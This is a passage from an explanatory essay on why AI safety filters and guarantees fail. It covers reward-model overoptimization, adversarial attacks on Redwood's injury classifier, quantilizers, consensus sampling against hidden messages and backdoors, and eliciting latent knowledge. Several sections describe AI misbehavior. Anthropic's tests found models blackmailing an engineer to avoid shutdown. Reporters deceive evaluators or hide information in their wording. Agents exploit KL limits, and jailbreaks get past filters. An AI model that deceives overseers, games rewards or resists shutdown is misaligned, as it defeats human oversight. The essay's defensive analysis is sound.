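Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on ordinary answers, and K measures how rarely the original model gives the kind of answer the better policy gives. More drafts shrink the first term, because at least one is more likely to be good, but they increase the second, because at least one is also more likely to be badly overrated. Huang and colleagues proved that for some problems the regret actually grows as ε√n.

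For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the reward model is exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, which is worthless but which it rates 1. Its root-mean-square error is 0.01, which would look excellent in a test. If no other answer has a reward of 1, the draft it rates highest out of 10,000 will be worthless 63 percent of the time.

When Huang and colleagues applied best-of-n to school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of drafts grew, while the predicted reward remained high. They also designed a method that limits how much it favors any one answer, and proved that more drafts do not weaken its guarantee. Its regret still depends on K and ε, and they proved that no method can avoid this in the worst case.

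### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL limit is meant to keep the new model close to answers on which the reward is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this solves the problem depends on how the largest errors are distributed. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When errors make the predicted reward heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

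Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² for large t, so that a reward above one million occurs once in a trillion answers. If a modified model gives such answers once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward is at least 100 higher, but its KL divergence from the original model is under 0.002 nats. If true quality is not also heavy-tailed, its average hardly changes.

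Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading for safety purposes, because the theorem is about a failure to improve, not a disaster. Still, a kind of answer that used to occur once in a trillion answers now occurs once in 10,000, and if those answers are harmful, a strict KL limit has not prevented them.

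Kwa and colleagues also proved that gradually relaxing the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit if the errors and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true quality has no upper limit. Of these assumptions, independence is the doubtful one, as they acknowledge.

Their tests of two open reward models mostly suggested light tails. They sampled 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 answers from a chat model, and also searched directly for text with a very high reward. The best text they found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Later reward models may have heavier tails, but a developer can prevent this by capping the reward. A capped reward can still be inaccurate, as in the example with 10,000 drafts, where the reward never exceeds 1.

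### Redwood Research's injury classifier

People can also search for a filter's errors. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to build a filter that would withstand such searches, made at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt. The researchers chose injuries because ordinary readers can recognize them, though they are hard to define.

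The team trained a first version of the classifier on about 166,000 labeled story excerpts. Contractors then wrote excerpts that described injuries but that the classifier rated as safe, and the team retrained it on these. In a later round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The team also blocked any excerpt with an estimated injury probability above about 0.2 percent. This blocked roughly a quarter of harmless excerpts, but readers liked the remaining continuations about as much as unfiltered ones.

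The final classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious excerpts in a new sample of 100,033 from the ordinary source. By the exact binomial method, its miss rate on such excerpts is at most about 0.26 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Yet contractors using the tool needed only 26 minutes on average to find an injury the classifier would miss, up from 13 minutes for the first version. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

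The extra training did not measurably improve performance on ordinary excerpts, since the first version had also missed 2 of the 2,447. In a September 2022 reassessment, Redwood Research said that its original announcement had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its target. In about 40 minutes, a team member had found a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10 percent chance of injury. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' examples.

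Redwood did not regard this as proof that the approach must fail, since it had used small models, updated them rarely, and trained mostly on borderline injuries. The training examples were mostly borderline because contractors were paid to lower the classifier's score rather than to find its worst misses. Still, the two measurements illustrate how poorly average error predicts the results of a search. Theory also gives reason to expect difficulty. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models for which no much weaker filter can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

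### Moving to a new setting

Often nobody is searching for errors, and the filter simply moves somewhere new. Developers may have plenty of unlabeled cases from the new setting but no labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for this situation:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + D + λ

D measures how differently the two settings exercise the concept class. Take any two candidates and compare how often they disagree in each setting. D is the largest difference that any pair produces. λ is the combined error, old setting plus new, of the single candidate that does best across both. If we call that candidate h*, the proof takes three steps:

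1. In the new setting, the filter's error is at most the rate at which it disagrees with h*, plus the error of h* there.
2. By the definition of D, the filter and h* disagree at most D more often in the new setting than in the old one.
3. In the old setting, they disagree at most as often as the filter is wrong plus as often as h* is wrong.

Adding these up gives the bound. The developers can estimate D without labels, since they can check whether two candidates disagree about a case without knowing the right answer. This is an advantage over the density ratio and KL, which Ben-David and colleagues note cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. In practice, they can train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and if it succeeds easily, D may be large.

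The estimate needs a lot of data, however. For the pump's rectangles, with a million unlabeled settings from each place and 99 percent confidence, the bound includes an allowance of about 4 percentage points for sampling error. This makes the bound far too coarse for harms that occur one time in 1,000.

λ is the term that nobody can estimate without new labels. Suppose a children's ward uses exactly the same mix of settings as the adult wards, and in both places 20 percent of settings have rates that are safe for adults but overdoses for children. D is zero. A filter that is perfect for adults is wrong 20 percent of the time in the children's ward, and λ is 20 percent, because any candidate must be wrong about those settings in one place or the other. The unlabeled logs from the two wards look identical.

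*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a learner with labels only from the old environment cannot guarantee low error on two new problems that require different answers. The hospital therefore has to assume that λ is small or collect labels in the children's ward. Even a few labels help, and Ben-David and colleagues show how to weight a small new set against a large old one. Until the hospital has those labels, programming the pump to decline unfamiliar settings would not help, because none of the settings here would look unfamiliar.

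### Harm classifiers on unfamiliar data

Several recent experiments show how much accuracy harm classifiers lose on new data. In the most detailed, *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts. The malicious prompts included requests for dangerous information and instructions, hidden in emails, meant to hijack an AI agent. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models, then tested them in two ways. The usual test holds back random examples from every dataset, and the stricter one holds back a whole dataset.

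Fomin measures how often a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. With a classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, this happened 99.6 percent of the time in the usual test and 91.2 percent in the stricter one. The drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points for all four language models in the main comparison.

Some individual datasets show much larger changes in missed harm and false alarms. In one that consists mostly of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, the classifier missed 0.5 percent of attacks when it had trained on other examples from the same source, and 20.6 percent when it hadn't. On a collection of business emails, its false alarm rate rose from 0.8 to 17.4 percent. On another dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Results also varied greatly between models. A classifier built on Llama caught 98.9 percent of attacks in one held-out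 dataset, while one built on a small Qwen model caught none of them.

The gap may exist because classifiers learn to recognize which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing the source was enough to label their prompts correctly, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's source with 96.6 percent accuracy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was also large on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Removing 14 features that seemed specific to particular datasets barely changed the results. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, the best of which improved accuracy by 0.7 points. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the classifier.

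Other methods may lose less. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which tracks how signs of harmful intent develop through a language model's layers, reports a drop of 4 to 8 points in its *F1 score* when it trains on one dataset and tests on others. (F1 is a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed harms and false alarms.)

Changing the language can hurt a safety filter more than changing the dataset. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) tested filters on prompts in ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Amharic, and on English versions of the same prompts. A language model wrote realistic scenarios for each country, with two safe and two unsafe prompts per scenario, and native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations. Nearly half of the specialized filters had an F1 score of 53.1 or lower. Random guessing would score around 50, since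 about half of the prompts were unsafe.

Llama Guard and WildGuard, two widely used filters, mainly missed harm, while most of the others mainly raised false alarms. A developer therefore can't correct for a new language by making every filter stricter. General-purpose commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds.

Azime and colleagues trained a small filter on their own newly labeled data, which helped it perform about as well as filters up to 30 times its size. This fits the domain adaptation bound, because with labels from the new setting we no longer have to assume that λ is small. But the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so Fomin's results suggest that the filter may do worse on messages from real users.

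### Training on cases or on reasons

The same problem appears when labels are used to train a system's behavior directly. In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Anthropic's own models not to do this. Its main measure was how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

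They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations very similar to the tests. This reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new responses that were more likely to discuss the ethical reasons for acting well, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this data, about 85 million tokens (words or parts of words), the rate fell to about 1 percent.

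A dataset of 3 million tokens did as well as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. In the smaller dataset, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a careful answer in line with the principles Anthropic has written for Claude. The AI is never in a dilemma itself and takes no actions.

The difference was larger in a separate automated audit, which covered many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior there, but the model trained on advice did better than all the others compared. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much rarer in general. One released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had been trained on such cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later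 models.

The experiment doesn't fully establish that reasons generalize and examples don't. The larger set of test-like cases also contained ethical reasoning, so the variety of situations in the advice data may have mattered as well. The quality of the answers clearly mattered. When the team skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its principles, misbehavior in the main tests was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

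The advice data is useful to a developer because it makes the test more informative. A low score on situations unlike the training data is evidence that the improvement carries over to at least one new setting. The score doesn't bound C or λ for the next setting, and the audits measure only average rates over scenarios that Anthropic thought to include.

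## Guarantees from staying close to trusted behavior

Developers can also decide how far a system's behavior may move from behavior they already trust. Suppose a hospital's nurses have set its pumps by hand and chosen an overdose once in every 100,000 settings. If a new program makes no setting more than 100 times as likely as the nurses do, the density-ratio inequality limits its overdoses to one in every 1,000 settings. The hospital needs no filter or labeled settings to get this limit.

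The nurses' log replaces a large set of labeled safe examples. Nobody has reviewed its entries, but people who were trying to avoid harm produced them. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* proposes a similar comparison with a "natural" distribution to keep a system away from edge cases. Unlike the closure method, this approach tolerates harmful entries as long as they are rare. The hospital has to know how rare they are, but it can learn that from patient outcomes, without working out which settings are dangerous. By the rule of three, 300,000 infusions without an overdose would support an overdose rate of at most one in 100,000.

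### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to favor useful behavior within such a limit. A *quantilizer*, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, picks a random action from the top share q of a trusted distribution. For the pump, with q = 1 percent, it works as follows:

1. Take the settings that nurses would choose for this patient, each as often as they would choose it.
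2. Rank them by usefulness, such as how quickly they finish the treatment.
3. Keep the top 1 percent.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to how often nurses choose it.

A setting that nurses choose with probability P(x) now has probability zero or P(x)/q, or something in between if it straddles the cutoff, so no setting becomes more than 1/q = 100 times as likely. The worst case, one overdose in 1,000, occurs when every overdose is in the top 1 percent.

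The same limit holds for every definition of harm that assigns each behavior a number c(x) of zero or more. If Q(x) is the quantilizer's probability of choosing x, then

Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(x)c(x)

because each term on the left is at most 1/q times the matching term in the sum on the right. The developers never have to write c down. The inequality covers overdoses, slow organ damage and wasted drugs all at once, including harms that nobody has thought of.

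The guarantee fails if c can be negative, that is, if some behaviors have benefits the ranking ignores. A quantilizer limits how much more common a behavior becomes, but it can eliminate a behavior. Suppose nurses often use a risky drug that saves ten patients for each one it harms, and the ranking ignores both effects. The pump could then drop the uses that save lives and make the harmful ones 100 times as common. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proved that if the ignored effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the source has any guarantee.

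The cap makes a quantilizer less useful, but no other method with the same cap is more useful on average, because a quantilizer puts as much probability on the best behaviors as the cap allows. With q = 1 percent, its average choice is at the 99.5th percentile of what nurses do, while best-of-100 sampling, which has the same cap, averages about the 99th. The larger drawback is that a quantilizer can never do anything the source wouldn't do, so it would never discover a better treatment.

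Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the stated reward differed from the real goal. In one, a one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, but the real goal was to move forward without falling. In all three games, quantilizers did better than agents that maximized the stated reward. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot game, and only at the strictest setting, q = 1 percent. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the top-ranked demonstrations, so they only approximated the method in the theorem.

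### Keeping a language model on topic

A trusted source can also limit what an attacker gets out of a language model. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a health chatbot that someone is trying to use for tax fraud. They add a small *guide model* that has trained only on medical text. The system then handles each request as follows:

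1. The chatbot's main model drafts an answer y, with a length of N tokens.
2. The system compares the main model's probability of writing y with the guide's. It accepts y if the ratio is at most 2^(kN), where k sets how strict the test is.
3. If it rejects y, it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer.

The probability that the system gives the answer y is therefore at most

2^(kN) × T × (the guide's probability of y)

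This holds for every possible prompt, because the guide doesn't receive the prompt as input. An attacker can make the main model likely to explain tax fraud, but can't change the guide's low probability of writing about it.

Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. With k set to reject 10 percent of on-topic text, 95 percent of the off-topic test samples had a certified probability below one in 10 billion. For medical questions, they limited the probability of every off-topic answer in the test set to one in 100,000 while wrongly rejecting 15 percent of on-topic answers. The model's score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4 to 66.7 percent with that limit, and to 47.7 percent with a limit of one in 10 billion.

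These limits are weaker than they sound, because each applies to only one exact text. If there are more than 10 billion ways to word advice on tax fraud, a limit of one in 10 billion on each wording doesn't rule out giving such advice every time. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits over all forbidden texts is infeasible. Judging by the formula, the total would often be useless anyway. In the medical test, the value of k that best separated on-topic from off-topic text was 5.35, which makes 2^(kN) about 10³² for an answer of 20 tokens. The total would limit off-topic answers of that length only if the guide's own chance of writing one were below one in 10³².

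An on-topic answer can also be unsafe. A recommendation to run the pump at 100 milliliters per hour is medical text, and a small guide may not distinguish it from good advice. Because the guide evaluates the answer without the question, it can also accept an answer that fits a different question. Emde and colleagues describe a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower.

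### Combining several models

Some harms are impossible to find by inspecting an output. A model could hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image, or plant a security flaw in a long program. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, deal with this by comparing several models, without knowing which of them are safe. Their algorithm takes k models, an assumed number s of safe ones, and a maximum number of rounds R:

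1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate each model's probability of writing that answer.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If the algorithm rejects the answer, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If all three are equally likely to write an answer, the algorithm always accepts it. If one model writes it 90 percent of the time and the other two each write it 0.1 percent of the time, the algorithm accepts it only 0.33 percent of the time.

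The theorem is that, for every set of harmful answers, the chance of giving one is at most R times the average harm rate of the s safest models. The proof is short:

1. The chance of drawing an answer in any one round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability leaves the average of the s lowest.
2. For any answer, the average of the s lowest can't exceed the average over the s safest models.
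3. Adding this up over all harmful answers and at most R rounds gives the limit.

The proof does not limit how often the algorithm abstains. To do that, Kalai and colleagues assume that more than half of the models are safe and that the safe ones often agree. They measure agreement between two models by *overlap*, which is the sum, over all answers, of the lower of the two models' probabilities. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20 percent, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, where R is the number of rounds. Guaranteeing an abstention rate below 1 percent takes 44 rounds, which also raises the limit on harm to 44 times the safe models' rate. They prove that no other method improves on the algorithm's tradeoff between abstention and worst-case harm.

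In a small test, one of three image sources hid a 20-digit credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with R = 4 never leaked it in 30 trials and never abstained. But 30 trials can't rule out a leak rate of nearly 10 percent, and this attacker was easy to catch because it always produced the same picture for a given prompt and key.

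Low overlap is a serious problem for long answers. Even two safe language models may word a page of text so differently that their overlap is close to zero, and the algorithm then nearly always abstains. Kalai and colleagues say that overlap is much higher for yes-or-no decisions and other tightly specified answers. For longer answers, they suggest having large models give short hints to a small trusted model, which then writes the final text.

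*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that never abstains and excludes models it identifies as unsafe for a task, assuming that safe models outnumber unsafe ones. Kalai and colleagues' optimality proof suggests that if a method never abstains and uses only the models' probabilities for the current prompt, its worst-case harm factor is at least 1 divided by the chance that a round of consensus sampling succeeds. That factor is very large when models rarely agree. Excluding unsafe models could help, but safety then depends on identifying them correctly.

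The method also fails if the models share a weakness. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on many models, so there may be no safe majority for those prompts. The method is more promising against a backdoor that someone has planted in one model.

### Rare harms become more common

All three methods multiply whatever harm the source does. In the earlier example of a program that always chose the fastest setting, nurses chose an overdose between 10 and 11 milliliters per hour one time in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 1 percent that ranks by speed would choose one of these overdoses 10 percent of the time. That is a tenth as often as the original program, which always chose one, but 100 times as often as the nurses.

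To promise at most one overdose per million infusions with q = 1 percent, the hospital would need a source that causes at most one per 100 million. Confirming that takes about 300 million infusions without an overdose. The method avoids labeling, but proving that a harm is very rare still takes a very large number of observations.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a constant-factor increase in risk is acceptable for harms that a safe model would almost never cause. The credit card number in their test took 67 bits to encode, so about one in 10²⁰ ordinary images would contain it by chance. Multiplying that probability by 44 makes no practical difference. I find this convincing for hidden messages and deliberate sabotage, but not for ordinary mistakes such as a wrong dose, which trusted people make often enough to matter.

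### Ten steps

A limit on each step can give almost no protection over a long task. Suppose a pump gives ten doses in a row, and any single dose is safe but ten high ones are an overdose. Nurses choose a high dose 10 percent of the time, independently at each step, so they give ten in a row once in 10 billion times. A pump that picks each dose from the fastest 10 percent gives a high dose every time, so it always causes an overdose. The pump stays within its limit at every step, because it makes a high dose only 10 times as likely as the nurses do, but over the whole sequence it makes an overdose 10¹⁰ times as likely.

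| Share kept at each step (q) | Limit for one step | Limit for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1,024 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 10 billion times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10²⁰ times |

To keep the total factor at 100, each step's factor could be only about 1.58, so the pump would have to choose from the top 63 percent of doses. Consensus sampling has the same problem. With R = 3, one response can leak at most 2 bits of a 67-bit secret, but after 34 responses the bound no longer rules out a leak of the whole secret.

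One solution is to rank whole plans. A pump that picks from the top 1 percent of ten-dose sequences makes no sequence more than 100 times as likely as under the trusted behavior. But it has to predict the entire treatment in advance and can't optimize each dose as strongly.

The multiplication also disappears if harm adds up, with each dose doing its own harm regardless of the others. Choosing each dose from the top 10 percent then raises the expected total harm by at most a factor of 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes this case to tasks where actions change the situation, and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in a reasonable time. It treats unknown harm as a penalty added to the reward. For the ten doses, the description of each situation would have to include how much of the drug the patient had already received. Developers would have to know which past events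 matter, which is part of what they were trying to avoid specifying.

### When the source meets something new

Nurses who are careful with adults may choose harmful doses in a children's ward. The cap still holds there, but it is a multiple of the nurses' harm rate in that ward, which nobody has measured.

For AI systems, the source is usually a model that imitates trusted people, and it may give some probability to actions those people would never take. Suppose the nurses would never run the pump at 100 milliliters per hour in the new ward, but the imitation has no data from there and gives that rate a 1 percent chance. A quantilizer with q = 1 percent that ranks by speed would choose that rate every time. This would still be within the limit of 100 times the imitation's probability.

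Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved a general version of this for an idealized imitator that considers every computable pattern of behavior and favors simple ones. Compare two theories of how the trusted people act:

- They always act as they have so far.
- They act that way until some event that has never happened before, then do whatever earns the most reward.

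Both theories fit the data equally well until the event happens. If the second takes 20 more bits to write down, the imitator must give it about a millionth of the weight of the first. An agent can wait for the event and then pursue reward without restraint, while its KL divergence from the imitator is only about 20 bits (14 nats). More data doesn't help much, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

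Cohen and colleagues note that current systems are too weak to show this failure in full. They found a milder version when they trained a language model with a KL penalty, and described the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, much like the agents with a mentor. In theory this avoids the problem, but the exact method is infeasible to compute, and they could not test it.

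### Measuring the risk of a change

The factor 1/q covers the worst case, in which the new system favors the most harmful behaviors in the source. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) instead estimates a new policy's risk from the source's past actions, each of which has a recorded loss, such as 1 for an overdose and 0 otherwise. It averages these losses, weighting each one by the density ratio of its action. If the new policy avoids the settings that led to overdoses, its estimated risk is low even if it differs greatly from the nurses' policy.

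The method starts with a policy close to the trusted one and gradually raises the cap on the density ratio, stopping before the estimated risk plus a safety margin exceeds the user's limit. Under some stability conditions, the expected loss then provably stays within the limit for a finite sample. In tests on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on infeasible designs.

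This addresses the complaint that a fixed cap is arbitrary, but it requires labels again, since someone must record which past actions did harm. It also assumes the environment stays the same. If nurses cause an overdose in one of every 100,000 infusions, a log of 10,000 infusions has about a 90 percent chance of containing no overdoses, in which case it provides no evidence about which settings the new policy should avoid.

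## Labels, severity and the harm that actually occurs

A filter can permit harm even if it agrees with the label on every behavior it is applied to in use. Some labels may be wrong. Even correct labels may not distinguish a fatal overdose from a slight one, or may be assigned to one drug at a time when the danger comes from combining two.

### Random mistakes

Random labeling errors are the easiest kind to correct. Suppose tired nurses mark 10 percent of harmful settings as safe and 1 percent of safe settings as harmful. In a test, the pump permits 10,000 settings, and the nurses mark 189 of them as harmful. If h is the share of these settings that are truly harmful, then

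0.0189 = 0.9h + 0.01(1−h)

which gives h = 1 percent. In general,

h = (share marked harmful − b) / (1 − a − b)

where a is the chance that nurses mark a harmful setting as safe, and b is the chance that they mark a safe one as harmful.

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) uses the same divisor to correct the training process. If a and b are both 10 percent, a filter receives a penalty of 1.125 each time it disagrees with a label and −0.125 each time it agrees. Correct answers agree with the label 90 percent of the time, so their average penalty is 0, while wrong answers disagree 90 percent of the time and average 1. The filter's average penalty therefore equals its true error rate, and as *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) explains, minimizing this penalty on noisy labels is equivalent to minimizing the ordinary error on clean ones.

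Under the usual bounds, the correction requires about 1.6 times as many labels for the same precision, because the two charges are 1.25 points apart instead of 1. If nurses mislabel 40 percent of settings, it requires 25 times as many, and at 50 percent the labels contain no information.

When harm is rare, the result also depends heavily on b. If the nurses wrongly mark 1.5 percent of safe settings as harmful, instead of 1 percent, the same test implies that h is 0.44 percent. If a developer assumes b is 2 percent, the estimate is negative. Training can produce negative estimates even when the flip rates are right, and *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) links these to overfitting, as in positive-unlabeled learning. If nurses overlook some harm but never mark a safe setting as harmful, the settings they call safe are in effect unlabeled, and *Classification with Asymmetric Label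 Noise* (2013) notes that the problem reduces to learning from positive and unlabeled examples.

All of this assumes that every harmful setting is equally likely to be mislabeled. If nurses label most settings correctly but usually mark rates between 10 and 11 as safe, the correction won't stop the pump from learning to permit those rates.

### When raters disagree

Raters can also disagree about whether a message is harmful without any of them making a mistake. Let η be the share of raters who would call a message harmful. If one randomly chosen rater supplies the label, any filter is wrong about that message with probability at least the smaller of η and 1−η. The lowest error any filter can achieve is the average of this smaller value over all messages. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) study how to estimate it in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels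 and calibration*.

A recent dataset gives a rough estimate of the error that rater disagreement makes unavoidable. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), two or more people independently labeled each of 225 prompts, with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they called about half of the prompts harmful, two random raters disagreed about 22.5 percent of the time. When a random rater calls a prompt harmful with probability η, two raters disagree with probability 2η(1−η), which is between one and two times the lowest error any filter can achieve on that prompt. So even the best filter would disagree with a random rater's label about 11 to 23 percent of the time.

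Even an agnostic bound can't go below this floor. But the prompts were deliberately borderline, so the floor would be much lower for ordinary messages.

A dataset with few raters per item makes the floor look too low. If 30 percent of people would call a message harmful, the true floor for that message is 30 percent, but samples of three raters give 21 percent on average. With one rater per message, the estimate is always zero, because there is no second rater to disagree.

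The floor limits how often a filter can agree with a random rater, not how accurate it can be. If most nurses recognize an overdose, a filter that follows the majority can be right every time. Ushio and colleagues describe an image dataset on which an actual classifier's error was lower than the estimated floor. The raters had seen shrunken images, while the official labels effectively came from the originals.

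Some disagreement depends on who is judging. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 predicted a person's ratings with an average error of 19.5 points when given examples of that person's other ratings, and 25.6 points when given average ratings instead. A filter could therefore adapt to each user, but this makes sense mainly for content that affects only that user. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected about 32 ratings for each of 1,000 prompt-image pairs, and raters were much more likely to answer "not at all harmful" when judging harm to themselves than harm to other people.

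Experts don't necessarily agree more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to messages about mental health, using the same detailed rubric. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another emphasized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

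Averaging these ratings would produce a standard that none of the three psychiatrists holds, so someone has to decide which standard the filter should follow. Three people are too few to estimate how common each view is, but the study is good evidence that a developer can't treat expert disagreement as random noise.

### Labelers who are fooled

Nurses can also all agree and be wrong. Suppose they judge each setting by the patient's pulse, and some overdoses damage the liver without affecting the pulse. The nurses will mark these overdoses as safe every time.

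The learner then has two candidate sets, the settings that are safe and those that look safe on the monitor. If the nurses have labeled only overdoses that affect the pulse, both sets fit the labels. Once they label a hidden overdose as safe, that label rules out the correct set and leaves the wrong one. More labels of the same kind cannot reverse this.

*ARC's first technical report* (Alignment Research Center, 2021) presented a version of this problem for advanced AI, called *eliciting latent knowledge*. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond that people can see only through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and make the camera show it still in place. A model that predicts events in the room might represent the theft internally, even though the picture looks fine. Developers want to train a *reporter*, a program that reads the model's internal state and answers questions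 such as whether the diamond is still there.

This training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* reports what the model's internal state implies about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. They agree whenever the person would be right, so labels for those cases can't distinguish them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this into two theorems. An agent is *honest* in their sense if it gives the answer it considers most probable, and *robustly capable* if it earns the most reward possible under every change in its environment. The theorems are:

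- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent gives the answers the evaluator would believe, not honest ones.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent. This holds for any training method that has no preference among robustly capable agents.

The second result shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. Real training methods are biased toward certain kinds of rules, such as simpler ones, and a direct translator might be simpler. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on good behavior alone, but not methods that favor honest reporters in some other way.

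Researchers have proposed many such methods. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in a contest and paid out $274,000 in prizes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each of the main approaches:

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the model's internal state | A human simulator uses the state as a random seed to choose among situations a person would think possible |
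| Penalize reporters that would help predict what people believe | A scrambled human simulator works just as well but is useless for any other task |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with its own task | The reporter hides information in its wording, or in answers that nobody can check |
| Require similar internal states to produce similar answers | A small change in the state, such as adding the word "not", can represent a large change in the world |
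| Limit how much of the internal state the reporter can use | Predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes less information than finding out what is true |
| Compress the internal state before the reporter sees it | The compression step simulates the person and keeps only what they would believe |

These counterexamples are worst cases. They show that a proposal has no guarantee, but it may still work in practice. The center was unsure whether the last one is computationally feasible. It expected a real compression step to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

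A different kind of evidence is a more reliable solution, where it is available. A blood test would reveal the hidden overdose, and one such result would rule out the monitor-based rule. Other researchers propose giving human judges AI assistants, or having two AI systems debate in front of them, to make the judges harder to fool. Both methods reduce the number of cases in which "safe" differs from "looks safe", but neither guarantees that none remain.

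Declining to judge wherever the two candidates disagree also helps, but only until the data include a label from a labeler who was fooled. The same was true with the earlier theories of harm and of recorded harm.

### When the few misses are the worst ones

Average error also ignores how bad each harm is. Suppose 10,000 harmful settings reach the pump's filter. Of these, 9,990 would each keep a patient in the hospital for one extra day, and 10 would each kill a patient who had 40 years, or about 14,600 days, left to live. The filter blocks all the mild overdoses and permits the fatal ones. It misses only 0.1 percent of the harmful settings, but those account for 146,000 of the 155,990 days that would be lost without a filter, or about 94 percent.

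If no single mistake can cause more than S units of damage, a limit on severity follows directly from a limit on frequency:

average damage ≤ S × Pr(missed harm)

If n tests turn up no missed harm, the rule of three limits the average damage per use to 3S/n, where S is the worst possible damage. With S at 14,600 days, a limit of 0.01 days per infusion requires about 4.4 million tests. If S is 10 times as high, the same limit requires 10 times as many tests.

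Without a cap, the frequency of misses tells us nothing about average damage, because a miss that is half as likely could be twice as bad. The developer then needs to know how quickly the probability of extreme damage falls. Suppose the chance that a harmful behavior does more than t units of damage is 1/tᵏ, for t of 1 or more. The worst 0.1 percent of harmful behaviors then cause the following share of all damage:

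| k | Share of damage from the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 10% |
| 1.1 | 53% |

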